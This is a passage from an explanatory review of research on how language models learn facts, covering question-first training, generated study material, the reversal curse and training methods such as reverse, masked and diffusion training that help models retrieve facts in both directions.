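The order in which the model learned explains the difference. It first memorised the questions and answers about the people in the first half. Each question links only a name and an attribute, so the model stored the attributes with the names. It then improved on the same people's biographies and connected them with what it had learned from the questions. Its accuracy rose later on the held-out people's biographies, and then on questions about them. Allen-Zhu and Li compare this to a student who prepares for an exam by memorising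 past papers.

In this experiment, questions and answers made up 80% of the training text, and larger shares gave better results. According to the paper, only 2% of Llama's training text came from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. The size of the benefit at more realistic proportions is therefore uncertain.

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction-tuned Language Models are Better Knowledge Learners*, tested the idea on models that had already trained on a large amount of real text. They trained the 7- and 70-billion-weight versions of Llama 2 on Wikipedia articles about films from 2023, most of which were too recent for the models' original training. The 7-billion version answered 9.5% of questions about these articles correctly before this training and 27.6% after it. Fine-tuning on questions about other films raised the score to 30.3%. At that point the model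 could predict the articles' text almost perfectly. The original model scored 72.2% when the relevant article was included in the prompt.

The researchers then tried training the model first on questions about other films, next on a mixture of those questions and the matching articles, and finally on the new articles. This raised its score to 48.1%. A simpler method, which skipped the first stage, raised the 70-billion-parameter model's score from 46.4% to 62.7%.

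One of their examples suggests why the order matters. In the article on *Oppenheimer*, the sentence "Editing was handled by Jennifer Lame" does not mention the film, so the model has to connect the editor with the film's title while it trains on the article. Questions such as "Who handled the editing of Oppenheimer?", with their answers, state that connection directly. Training on many of them first may make the model more likely to form such connections when it later trains on a new article.

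The researchers kept the training texts the same and changed only whether each question came before or after its article. When they repeated each question and article three times in a row, putting the question first gave 38.2%, against 27.2% with the article first. When they instead went through all the films three times, the results were closer, at 45.9% and 43.2%. The order may therefore matter less when questions and articles alternate over a longer period, as they would in a large mixed training set.

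The benefit also carried over to other subjects. When the first-stage questions and articles were about topics other than film, the 7-billion version still scored 36.9% on the film questions, compared with 23.6% for ordinary fine-tuning on the same topics. Some developers now add questions to pre-training text on a large scale. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes adding them to web documents to state what the documents only imply.

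### Study material that the model writes itself

Rewording adds limited variety, because there are only so many ways to say the same thing. In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) asked a model to propose ways of studying a document, such as placing events on a timeline, linking them to related facts or quizzing itself. The model then applied each method to the document, and the researchers trained it on the results.

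Before any further training, a Llama model with 8 billion weights correctly answered 7.4% of 3,449 obscure questions whose answers are in Wikipedia. Training it on repeated copies of the articles raised this to 15.9%, training on paraphrases to 25.7%, and training on generated questions and answers to 47.9%. Training on study material the model wrote itself raised it to 66.3%, about the same as the original model's score when given the articles. Each method that generated text produced about 4 billion words.

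Lin and colleagues checked whether the study material worked better because it contained more of the answers. In a sample of 100 questions, the generated questions and answers covered slightly more of the answers than the study material did. The study material was more varied, with less repeated wording between texts about the same article. The researchers suggest that this variety explains its success, but they did not test it separately from the other differences between the methods.

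The method was much less effective on a larger body of text. The researchers generated 1 trillion tokens from all 6 million Wikipedia articles and trained an 8-billion-weight model on them together with ordinary pre-training text. The model's score on SimpleQA, the larger set from which they had taken the obscure questions, rose from 7.3% to 23.5%. That is close to the 24.9% of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights. It is far below the 66.3% on the smaller task, which used about 0.1% of Wikipedia's articles. Many of the articles were probably in the model's original training text, so some of the improvement may come from making stored facts retrievable. The scores cannot show how much, because the researchers tested only whether the model could answer the questions.

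### From invented people to web text

Web text already provides much of the variety that Allen-Zhu and Li had to create. Many pages describe a famous person in different words and orders, while an obscure person may appear only on a single page and its copies. If the biography results carry over to web text, models should store rare facts in a form that questions cannot reach, which fits the large retrieval gap between rare and popular facts that Calderon and colleagues found. But popular facts also appear more often, and researchers cannot separate the effect of frequency from the effect of variety in web data.

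A model already trained on web text is also better prepared to learn new facts than one trained from scratch. Jiang and colleagues trained Llama 2 on Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies, and it got 29.6% of the answers right without being trained on questions about other invented people. They attribute such results to the questions and answers in its original training text. With their questions-first method, the score rose to 58.1% on subjects other than biography. The complete failure in the original experiments is therefore probably an extreme case, and a web-trained model would more often fail on some facts than on all of them.

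Prior exposure also matters when developers continue pre-training on new documents. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) found that models briefly learned new facts about entities that had been common in their earlier training, and learned almost nothing about rare ones. When a Llama model with 1 billion weights was trained on the documents for 100 passes, its predictions of the text improved and then levelled off, but its factual recall peaked after three to five passes and then collapsed.

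Researchers have tested several forms of augmentation on real text. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) trained OLMo 2, an open model with 7 billion weights, on blog posts, forum posts and textbook passages that other models had generated. The three kinds of text worked about equally well, though a mixture was best for multiple-choice questions about facts and textbook passages were best for questions that required inference. In a separate comparison, adding surrounding knowledge helped about as much as adding paraphrases. *AFCS* (2026) picks out facts from a document and generates text about each one. This improved answers on PopQA, a set of questions about entities of varying popularity, more than a method that mainly varied the wording. The gains were largest for rare and moderately popular entities.

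*KItCAT* (Pulivarthi, Bhushan and colleagues, 2026) introduces an alternative that needs fewer resources, meant for manuals and technical documents, which seldom repeat a fact. The method randomly corrupts some of the input tokens during training, so the text differs slightly each time. It did better than ordinary continued pre-training across several datasets and model families. The corruption plausibly makes it harder for a model to rely on the exact preceding words, the reliance that made facts from the single biographies unretrievable.

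Rewording can only help with facts that the training text already contains. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a diagnostic test by the developers of a large web-trained model. They found web pages that helped to answer benchmark questions, checked whether their training text already included them, and confirmed that training on these pages raised the model's scores. They used the pages only for this test, so that the benchmark would not shape the final training data, but the results led them to treat factual web pages as a separate part of that data.

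## Facts retrievable in only one direction

The biographies that Allen-Zhu and Li reworded and shuffled all began with the person's name, and their questions gave the name and asked for an attribute. Rewording and shuffling did not help the model answer reverse questions, which gave the attributes and asked for the name.

*The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) gave reversal failure the name most researchers use. The experiments used GPT-3, GPT-4 and the first Llama, which are several generations old, so the numbers below come from the first report of the finding and do not measure current systems.

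### Invented celebrities

Web text usually gives a well-known fact in both orders, so Berglund and colleagues needed facts that could not already be in the models' training data. They had GPT-4 invent celebrities, each with a description meant to fit only that person, and divided them into sets of 30. In the name-first set, the name always comes before the description, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". In the description-first set, the order is reversed, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". A third set gave each fact in both orders, in separate documents. The researchers didn't test the models on this set but included it in the hope that the models would learn the general pattern that facts come in both orders.

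Each fact appeared in 30 paraphrases that kept its order, for a total of 3,600 short documents. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 models of four sizes on these documents, then tested each fact with ten new prompts and counted only exact matches as correct. The table gives the results for the largest model, which has 175 billion weights.

| Order in training | Correct when the question keeps the order (%) | Correct when the question reverses it (%) |
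|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| Description first | 96.7 | 0.1 |

The 50% is lower than the 96.7% partly because a long description is harder to match exactly than a name. The reversed scores were near zero, whereas a model that picked one of 30 invented names at random would be right 3.3% of the time. Accuracy on reversed questions stayed near zero when Berglund and colleagues varied the training settings, enlarged the data to 40,000 documents and repeated the experiment with a Llama model.

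Counting exact answers could miss partial learning. The correct name might have become more probable without becoming the most probable answer, as happens with some facts that repeated sampling fails to produce. The researchers therefore gave 12 fine-tuned models, three of each size, the descriptions from the name-first set and compared the probability of the correct name with that of a randomly chosen wrong one. They found no significant difference in any model. In 11 of the 12, the correct name was slightly less probable than the random one, so there is no sign that training on "A is B" helped the models get from B to A, even by a small amount that a larger test would have detected.

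Berglund and colleagues found the same failure when they trained Llama models on instructions that paired a question with its answer. When the instruction gave the question first, the models answered over 80% of the questions correctly. When it gave the answer first ("Answer with this when you see that question"), they scored below 7%, which the researchers attribute to chance.

But the same models can easily reverse a fact that is in the prompt. The researchers put each statement into the prompt in one order, along with three worked examples, and asked about it in the other order. GPT-3 models of all sizes answered every question correctly, except the smallest, which scored 96.7% on one of the two sets. The models can therefore infer "B is A" from "A is B", but they cannot get from B to A when the fact is only in their weights. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*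 (2026) supports this with controlled training on invented relations. It attributes the failure to the order of the text, since the models in its experiments did understand inverse relations.

People also find it harder to recall things backwards. For example, most recite the alphabet more slowly in reverse. Berglund and colleagues note the similarity but know of no human case where backward recall fails as completely as it did in their models.

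### Parents and children

To test whether the same happens with real facts, Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the parents of the 1,000 most popular celebrities on IMDb. It named the parent 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When they gave GPT-4 the parent's name and asked for a child, it succeeded for 33% of the pairs. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name Tom Cruise as her son.

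The two percentages have different bases. The researchers asked the reverse question only about pairs GPT-4 had supplied, so it failed on two-thirds of the facts it had already given in the other direction.

This test is harder to score than the one with invented celebrities, because a parent may have several children. The researchers' prompt gives Malia as an example of a child of Barack Obama, but a model that answered "Sasha" would also be correct and would still fail a test that expected Malia. The researchers therefore asked each reverse question ten times and counted a success if the expected name came up at least once.

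*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) defines reversal more exactly than "A is B" and "B is A". If a fact has the form

A R B,

where R is a relation, then its reverse is

B R⁻¹ A,

where R⁻¹ is the inverse relation. For "is the mother of", the inverse is "is a child of". Simply swapping the names would make Tom Cruise the mother of Mary Lee Pfeiffer.

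The inverse statement always follows from the original. If Mary Lee Pfeiffer is Tom Cruise's mother, then he is her child. But the question "Who is her child?" may have more than one correct answer, because she may have other children. A description that fits several people, such as "a composer", raises the same problem.

The celebrity experiment has other weaknesses. The researchers could not check the order in which GPT-4's training data presented each fact, though they suspect that few documents name the parent before the child. GPT-4 may also have been trained to avoid giving information about private individuals, so the researchers tested the original Llama models, which had no such training. These models were also much better at naming parents than children. The results make it likely that reversal failure affects real facts, but they do not measure how much of the gap it causes.

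### Inverse search in models trained from scratch

Fine-tuning a finished model on a few thousand short sentences is very different from pre-training. In Part 3.2 of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li tested reversal, which they call inverse search, in models that learned the facts from the start. They used the same invented biographies as before. In one question, the model must give the first name of the person who studied Communications at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was born on October 2, 1996 in Princeton, and worked for Meta Platforms in Menlo Park. The answer is Anya.

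Of the ten kinds of question, the hardest gave only a birth date and asked for the full name, and the easiest gave every attribute and asked only for the first name. A birth date alone may fit several people, but a model that had linked dates to names would still get some of the hardest questions right.

The models scored close to zero on even the easiest questions about people not covered by the training questions. Training on the questions alongside the biographies instead of after them made no difference. Giving each person five reworded and shuffled biographies, with the full name at the start of every sentence, did not help either. The results were the same with other network designs and with larger models that trained on 50 times as many people.

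Unfamiliarity with the task cannot explain these scores, because the models had practised on inverse questions about the other half of the people.

Accuracy improved only when the researchers rewrote the biographies so that some attributes came before the name. In one version, each biography ends with "The person's name is Anya Briar Forger." A question that gives the attributes and asks for the name then follows the order of the text, so it is no longer an inverse search.

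Allen-Zhu and Li also tested GPT-4 on passages that had probably appeared many times in its training data. Given a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice*, it produced the next sentence 65.9% of the time and the preceding one 0.8% of the time. Few human readers could produce the preceding sentence either, so the researchers added Chinese idioms and lines of poetry, which they say many high-school graduates in China can complete in either direction. GPT-4 had great difficulty with these too.

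GPT-4 did better with the Bible. When asked for the verse before a given one, it could write down the given verse's number, subtract one and recite the verse with the new number. Allen-Zhu and Li explain that Bible texts on the web have verse numbers both before and after each verse, so a model can learn to recall the number from the verse as well as the verse from the number.

In controlled experiments, language models could not retrieve facts in reverse at all unless the training text already stated them in the reversed order. These results are much weaker evidence of how often a commercial model will fail on a reverse question, because that depends on how many facts its training text gives in only one order.

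### The directional gap in 2026

In WikiProfile, the gap between the two directions is much smaller than in the original experiments. With thinking off, GPT-5 passes both direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it has stored and both reverse questions for 74%. Calderon and colleagues found lower scores on reverse questions than on direct ones for every model except Gemini 2.5 Flash. Thinking narrows the gap in most models.

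GPT-5 passes all four questions for about 65% of its stored facts. It therefore reliably gives about 18% of its stored facts only in the direct direction, about 9% only in the reverse direction, and about 8% in neither. So a direct question is not always easier than a reverse one. This may be because the researchers took each fact's direction from a single Wikipedia page, while other pages in the training text may give the two entities in the opposite order.

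The tests for storage ask for the same answer as the direct questions, so comparing only stored facts could have favoured direct questions. Calderon and colleagues checked this by repeating the comparison on all the facts, stored or not, and by comparing answers of the same type, such as people with people. Reverse questions were still harder in both checks.

The gap may also look smaller than it is because researchers add details to reverse questions so that each has only one answer. The film *There's Still Tomorrow* opened at the 18th Rome Film Festival, but other films did too, so the reverse question also names the director, Paola Cortellesi. A model that has linked Cortellesi to her film could answer without using the festival.

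*PROOF* (September 2026) subtracts each model's score on reverse questions from its score on direct ones. The difference ranges from −6.9 points for a small Granite model to +7.2 for a small Ministral model. Twelve models did clearly better on direct questions, and the Granite model did clearly better on reverse ones. Qwen3.6-27B, the model with the best overall score, had a difference of only 0.9 points, which is within the margin of error. *PROOF* concludes that neither a model's family nor its overall score predicts the size of its gap.

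### Picking the answer from a list

In the four-option multiple-choice part of WikiProfile, reverse questions were easier than direct ones for nine of the 13 models and about equally hard for the other four. Calderon and colleagues argue that a model without a link in the reverse direction should struggle in any format, so they conclude that the models have linked the two entities in both directions and that the problem is recall.

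Multiple-choice options can let a model answer a reverse question without retrieving the fact in reverse. One reverse question in WikiProfile asks which band the bassist Bobby Paterson formed with three former members of Friends Again, and its options are Love and Money, Friends Again, Set the Tone and Deacon Blue. A model can start from each band's name and try to recall its bassist. If it retrieves Paterson from "Love and Money", which is the direction of the original text, it could choose correctly even if it can't retrieve the band from his name.

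In *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned six chat models on Berglund and colleagues' name-first and description-first facts, then asked open and multiple-choice questions in both directions. The table shows the results for one of the six, Llama 3 with 8 billion weights. The open-question score is the share of the correct answer's words that appear in the model's reply. Random guessing would score 25% on the multiple-choice questions.

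| Order in training | The question gives | Open question (%) | Multiple choice (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | the name | 94.4 | 71.8 |
| Name first | the description | 2.7 | 78.3 |
| Description first | the name | 4.9 | 28.1 |
| Description first | the description | 86.1 | 31.4 |

With name-first facts, the model almost never produced the name when given the description, but it picked the right name from a list 78.3% of the time. WikiProfile shows the same pattern. With description-first facts, the model scored close to chance on both kinds of multiple-choice question. This is especially odd for names, because the model could produce the name without help but could not pick it out of four options. The other five models and a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model gave similar results.

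To find out why, Lin and colleagues asked four of the models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing an answer. Depending on the model and the question, 70% to 100% of these facts began with a name. Starting with the name works for name-first facts, because the model has learned to go from the name to the description. It fails for description-first facts, because the model can't retrieve the description from the name. One model had learned that the composer of "Abyssal Melodies" is Uriah Hawthorne. Given the description and four names, it wrote that the composer was Xavier Pendleton, one of the wrong options, and chose him.

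Lin and colleagues take the success with name-first facts as evidence that models do understand that A and B are equivalent. They reject the simpler explanation that a model picks the option that appeared near the description in training. Names and descriptions appeared together in the same way in the description-first set, yet the models failed on it.

This argument counts equally against a link stored in both directions, because such a link should let a model recognise the answer whichever part of the fact came first in the training text. The results fit better with a link in one direction only, which the model can use in a multiple-choice question when the first part of the fact is a name. Berglund and colleagues compared probabilities and found no trace of a link from the description to the name, which supports this reading.

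In WikiProfile, the answer to a reverse question is often the title of the Wikipedia page, so the options in the multiple-choice version are mostly names from which a model has learned to retrieve other things. Good multiple-choice scores are therefore weak evidence that the reverse link exists. Current models clearly have that link for many facts, because GPT-5, given no options, reliably answers reverse questions about 74% of the facts it has stored. For the facts it can only recognise, the reverse link may be too weak to produce the answer in some cases and absent in others.

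Repeating the probability test of Berglund and colleagues on these facts could separate the two, by showing whether mentioning Paterson in the question makes "Love and Money" more probable than other Scottish bands. If it does, a better prompt or more samples might produce the answer. If it doesn't, the model can retrieve the fact only once the band's name is in the text, whether the user supplies it or the model guesses it.

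## Why reversal fails and which training repairs it

The link from "Bobby Paterson" to "Love and Money" may be missing because ordinary training never requires the model to predict in that direction. Suppose a training text contains two of the invented celebrity facts, each in one order only: "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'" and "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". If each name and title were a single token, next-token training would affect the model's answers to four questions about these facts as follows.

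| Question | What the model has to predict | Does training raise this probability? |
|---|---|---|
| What did Daphne Barrington direct? | the film, given Daphne | yes |
| Who directed "A Journey Through Time"? | Daphne, given the film | no |
| Who composed "Abyssal Melodies"? | Uriah, given the music | yes |
| What did Uriah Hawthorne compose? | the music, given Uriah | no |

In principle, the trained probabilities are enough to work out the missing ones. By Bayes' rule,

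p(Daphne given film) = p(film given Daphne) × p(Daphne) / p(film).

But using this rule means checking every person the model has learned about to see which of them lead to the film. A network given only the film's title does not run this search before it writes its next token.

### Predicting earlier words as well as later ones

If the direction of prediction causes the failure, a model that also has to predict the earlier words of the same sentences should avoid it. Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested this in *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* with GLM, a family of models that can train by ordinary next-token prediction or by blank infilling. In blank infilling, the model fills in a hidden stretch of text and can use the words on both sides of it. They fine-tuned GLM in both ways on the name-first facts of Berglund and colleagues.

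BICO is a training method for Llama models, which have no blank-infilling mode. It lets the model attend to later words as well as earlier ones, hides 15% of the tokens and trains the model to predict them. About half of the training steps remain ordinary next-token prediction, and the finished model still writes from left to right.

| Model | Training | Gives the description from the name (%) | Gives the name from the description (%) |
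|---|---|---|---|
| GLM, 2 billion weights | next-token | 69.3 | 0.0 |
| GLM, 2 billion weights | blank infilling | 72.0 | 88.0 |
| GLM, 10 billion weights | next-token | 72.0 | 0.0 |
| GLM, 10 billion weights | blank infilling | 63.3 | 74.0 |
| Llama, 7 billion weights | next-token | 67.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama, 7 billion weights | BICO | 69.7 | 68.3 |
| Llama, 13 billion weights | next-token | 58.7 | 0.0 |
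| Llama, 13 billion weights | BICO | 66.0 | 71.7 |

The sentences were the same in every row, so the training objective made the difference. Neither blank infilling nor BICO repaired the description-first facts. BICO made the right description more probable when the model received the name, but the model still hardly ever produced it. Lv and colleagues suspect this is because models learn in pre-training that one name can go with many descriptions. BICO also helped little outside the invented facts. On school maths problems rewritten to require working backwards from the answer, it raised accuracy from 5.3% to 6.5%.

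The training objective explains why the sentence about Daphne Barrington doesn't directly train the reverse answer. But pre-trained models have seen many facts in both orders, so they could have learned the general rule that a film's director is the person who directed it. They would then need to see a new fact in only one order to answer questions about it in either. There are two further explanations for why this doesn't happen.

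### Separate weights for each direction

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, studied a model simple enough to analyse exactly. It receives one token x and predicts one token y. Its score for y is

score(y given x) = xᵀ Θ y,

where x and y are the tokens' vectors and Θ is a square table of weights. In the simplest case, each vector has a 1 in one place and 0 everywhere else. If x is token number 3 and y is token number 7, the score is just the entry in row 3, column 7. The score for the reverse is the entry in row 7, column 3. Training on "x, y" raises the first entry and does nothing to raise the second.

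The researchers then gave the model a chance to learn the rule. Its training data contained every pair but one in both orders, and the last pair in one order only. They proved that, with high probability, the loss on the missing reverse order hardly falls however long the model trains:

reverse loss now / reverse loss at the start ≥ (training loss now / training loss at the start)^ε.

The number ε can be very small if the tokens' vectors are long enough. With ε = 0.01, for example, the training loss could fall to a thousandth of its starting value while the reverse loss stayed above 93% of its starting value. The result also covers fine-tuning from pre-trained weights.

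A loss that trained both directions equally would remove the asymmetry, but Zhu and colleagues point out that a model trained with it on "John is tall" would also learn to write "tall is John".

The proof depends on the tokens' vectors being fixed, random and almost unrelated, so that training on the other pairs does little to help the model with the last one. Real models learn their vectors, and related entities end up with related vectors. Zhu and colleagues extended the analysis to one-layer transformers, under further assumptions, and supported it with experiments on deeper transformers.

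### One entity, two representations

Transformers can learn the reversal rule under the right conditions. In *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, Wang and Sun (2025) trained ordinary transformers with 1 to 18 layers on invented facts, representing each entity by a single learned vector instead of a name. The training data gave every fact about one group of entities in both directions, and each fact about a second group in only one direction. The researchers then tested the models on the missing directions.

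The models' mean reciprocal rank was between 0.81 and 0.98. This measure averages a score for each question, which is 1 if the model ranks the right answer first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on. The models had learned to reverse a fact from examples of other facts, with no change to the architecture or the objective.

The researchers then gave each entity a name of two tokens, like a first name and a surname, and let ten entities share each token. With ordinary next-token training, accuracy on the missing directions was 0.0%, regardless of network depth.

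Wang and Sun suggest two reasons. The first is that the network represents an entity differently when reading its name than when predicting it. When "Mary Stone" appears in the input, the early layers combine the two tokens into a representation of her. When "Mary Stone" is the answer, the representation forms in the upper layers, just before the model writes her name. Training does not make the two representations match, so what the model learns about her as an answer is not linked to her as a subject.

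The second is that entities with similar names interfere with each other during learning. Let a and b be the representations of two entities, and α and β the activity that their names cause in the layer below. If g_a and g_b are the gradients that training computes for a and b, then one training step of size η on both changes a by

Δa = −η‖α‖² g_a − η(α·β) g_b.

The first term is the correction meant for a. The second is part of the correction meant for b, and it grows with the overlap between α and β. When two people share a surname, the correction for one therefore also disturbs the representation of the other.

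To test the first idea, the researchers trained a model to predict the next entity's internal representation, the one the early layers form when reading its name, instead of its tokens. This model learned to reverse facts. Its scores fell as the network became deeper and as more entities shared each token, which fits the idea about interference. With 20 entities per token, the deeper versions scored near zero. Replacing one layer with a "memory layer", which keeps different names almost entirely apart, greatly improved the results. But the memory layer did not help an ordinary next-token transformer, so Wang and Sun regard the mismatched representations as the main obstacle.

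The researchers acknowledge that both changes rely on information a general model would not have. They had to specify where in the network the entities' representations form, and the memory layer works only if each name belongs to exactly one entity and no entity has two names.

### Training on reversed text

The most direct repair is to train the model in the missing direction. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text twice, once as written and once backwards. Their example is a sentence about Tom Cruise's birth that ends "to Mary Lee Pfeiffer". Reversed word by word, it begins "Pfeiffer Lee Mary to" and ends with "Cruise", so the model has to predict Cruise's name from his mother's. Backwards text looks so different from normal English that the model can treat it as a second language, and it does not start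 writing backwards.

Reversing the order of every word in a text also reverses the names, which lowers accuracy when names are long. In a test with invented code names, word reversal gave 95.8% accuracy on the missing direction when names had two words, 16.9% with three and 2.0% with five. A version that kept the words of each name in order scored 100% at every name length. Another version, which cut the text into random segments and reversed the order of the segments but not the words within them, also scored 100%, provided that the segments could be at least as long as the names.

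The researchers then fine-tuned a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights on text about invented celebrities. The table shows its accuracy on questions that reverse the order of that text.

| Fine-tuning text | Name-first facts (%) | Description-first facts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| As written | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| Also reversed, keeping names in order | 89.7 | 6.0 |
| Also reversed in random segments | 99.0 | 70.0 |

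Reversing the training text while keeping only names in order does not help with description-first facts, because the answer is then a description and its words come out backwards. Reversing the order of random segments can keep much of a description intact.

After reverse training on Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies, models gave the full name almost every time when the question listed all six attributes, but they still scored about zero when it gave only the birth date. In the reversed biography, the name comes after all the attributes, so the model associates it with the whole combination, as it did with the employer in the original biographies.

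Pre-training on real text gave smaller gains. The researchers compared a model trained on 2 trillion tokens of ordinary text with models trained on 1 trillion tokens in both directions, all with 1.4 billion weights. Given a parent and asked for the celebrity child, the ordinary model gave the right name at least once in ten attempts 3.9% of the time. The best reverse-trained model, which kept names in order in 5% of its reversed text, did so 10.4% of the time.

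The model that was best at reversal did slightly worse on nine standard benchmarks, averaging 47.6% against the ordinary model's 49.4%. The model with random segments averaged 48.8% but found the child only 6.6% of the time. An ordinary model trained on 1 trillion tokens in one direction averaged 47.5%, so reverse training is more attractive to a developer who is short of text than to one who is short of computing power.

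Wang and Sun object that such methods avoid the problem, because the model still learns each direction from text that runs in that direction. Its success therefore does not show that it can infer one direction from the other.

### Training on text with words hidden

Training on hidden words seems less open to this objection because the text keeps its original order. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) examined what such training teaches by comparing three methods on four sets of invented facts. The methods included ordinary next-token prediction and BERT-style masked training, in which the model fills in hidden words.

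The third method, which Xu Pan and colleagues proposed in 2025, is for models that read only from left to right. The model reads a copy of a sentence with some words hidden, then trains on predicting the full sentence that follows. If the copy hides "Daphne Barrington" but shows the film's title, the model has to predict her name after reading the title.

The four sets were

- abstract facts about 1,000 entities and 20 relations, which the models learned from scratch;
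- comparisons between nonsense words, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon";
- the invented celebrities of Berglund and colleagues;
- a hierarchy of made-up categories, similar to dogs being a type of mammal.

Depending on the set, the models trained on some or most of the facts in both directions, and on the test facts in one direction only. For the last three sets, the researchers fine-tuned BERT-Large (340 million weights) and Gemma 3 (4 billion). Next-token training scored near zero on reverse questions in all four sets, and both kinds of masked training did better.

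Then they changed only which words they hid. They never hid the first entity of the fact, so the model never had to predict it. They could do this on three of the four sets.

| Facts | BERT-style training (%) | Hidden-word copy, then full sentence (%) | Either method, first entity never hidden (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 100 | 99.5 | 0 |
| Nonsense words | 60.2 | 16.7 | 0 |
| Celebrities | 86.4 | 45.0 | 0 |

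Even a model that can attend in both directions therefore learns to answer "Who directed 'A Journey Through Time'?" only if training sometimes makes it predict the director. For the left-to-right model on the abstract facts, sometimes hiding the first entity was nearly enough. The BERT-style model succeeded reliably only when training sometimes hid the first entity and sometimes the second.

In another test, a BERT-style model trained on the abstract facts with the second entity always visible scored 0% when asked for that entity in the original order. It had used the entity in every training example to predict other words, but had not learned to produce it. This complicates the main finding, because a model that never has to write a name in training may fail a reverse question because it hasn't learned to produce the name, as well as because it lacks a link to it.

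### Diffusion models

A masked diffusion model writes text by filling in hidden positions over several steps, in any order. Training hides a random share of the words, so the model has to predict the first entity of a sentence in some examples and the second in others. Researchers have found that these models have much less trouble with reversal than left-to-right models do.

*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* argues that hidden-word training is only part of the reason. Training on "___ is B" teaches the model to predict A when B is to the right of the gap. A reverse question has the form "B is ___", which puts B to the left, and the model has not trained on that order.

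The analysis explains the transfer in a model with one layer. The amount that B adds to the score for A is

α × Y(A, B),

where Y(A, B) is how strongly B anywhere in the text supports A, and α is the attention that the gap pays to B. Only α depends on the positions of the words. Training on the original sentence raises Y(A, B), and a reverse question uses the same number.

The experiments support this account. The researchers trained one-layer models on sequences in which a lower-case letter always came before its capital, then put the capital first and asked for the lower-case letter. The diffusion models were right 34% to 56% of the time, depending on sequence length, while left-to-right models scored 0%. Accuracy also depended on how the network represents positions. With ten-token sequences, it was 99.8% when position only adjusted attention according to distance, and 11.5% when each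 token's position was mixed into its vector, so that the token's contribution changed with its place.

The two word orders share only the lookup from B to A, which uses Y(A, B). To go from A to B, the model uses a different number, Y(B, A), which training raises when it hides B instead of A. The shared number therefore isn't evidence that the model stores a fact once and reads it in both directions. The diffusion model does better because one sentence trains both numbers.

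Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, found something similar in larger models, LLaDA with 8 billion weights and Dream with 7 billion. The first attention layer combines the wording of the relation with whichever entity is visible, and the next few MLP layers use this combination to look up the fact, so the direct and reverse questions have different lookup keys. When they edited a fact in the weights, they had to install the reverse direction separately. This raised accuracy on reverse questions from 22.4% to 63.2% in LLaDA and from 20.3% to 83.6% in Dream. Editing methods designed for left-to-right models gained less than three points in published results.

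### The identity bridge

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, claim to repair reversal with ordinary next-token training and without any reversed facts. They add sentences that connect an entity to itself and seem to contain no information. For a couple named Alice and Bob, the training data consists of these questions and answers:

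| Training question | Answer | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| The name of Alice's husband is? | Bob | the fact itself, repeated six times |
| The wife of Alice's husband is? | Alice | identity bridge for Alice |
| The name of Bob is? | Bob | identity bridge for Bob |

The researchers fine-tuned a Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion weights on 100 randomly matched couples, then tested it on reverse questions such as "The wife of Bob is?", where the answer is Alice. They repeated the experiment with parents and children. Accuracy on the reverse questions reached about 50% in both cases, compared with about zero for a model trained on the facts alone.

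They also give a mathematical explanation for a one-layer model. Gradient descent tends towards weights with a small "nuclear norm", a measure of size that is usually smaller for matrices with a simple structure. In a simplified version with only Alice and Bob, the rows of a table stand for the person in the question and the columns for the person in the answer, with Alice first in both. The unknown weight from Bob to Alice is x.

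When the training data contains only the fact, the table's rows are (0, 1) and (x, 0). The nuclear norm is 1 + |x|, which is smallest at x = 0, so the model learns no reverse link. The bridge sentences add a weight from each person to themselves, so the rows become (1, 1) and (x, 1). For x between 0 and 1, the norm is now √(4 + (1 − x)²), which is smallest at x = 1, so the simplest table that fits the training data now includes the link from Bob to Alice.

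The proof assumes that the model represents "wife" as the exact opposite of "husband". The method is also sensitive to details. Training on the more obvious sentence "The name of Alice is Alice" never taught the model the reverse, and it often answered that the wife of Bob was Bob. Accuracy was nearly 100% when the names were single-token numbers but about 10% when they were three tokens long, which fits Wang and Sun's finding that the difficulty begins with names. Accuracy also varied between 12% and 55% with the strength of weight decay, a training setting that keeps weights small.

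Training on the tautology "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" may also help teach the reverse fact. If the network works out that Alice's husband is Bob before it answers, the sentence trains it to go from Bob to his wife. The sentence also makes Alice a prediction target, which Coda-Forno and colleagues found necessary. But it does not name Bob, so the model has to make that connection itself. A developer would still have to write such a sentence for every fact and know the inverse of every relation.

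### One fact or two

Coda-Forno and colleagues argue that, for a language model, "A is B" and "B is A" are closer to two facts than one. People who call reversal a failure usually assume they are a single fact, which the model has learned but cannot reverse. The researchers compared the hidden states from which their successful models produced the answers for a fact and for its reverse, and found them far apart. In the BERT-style model, a fact was about as far from its reverse as from an unrelated fact.

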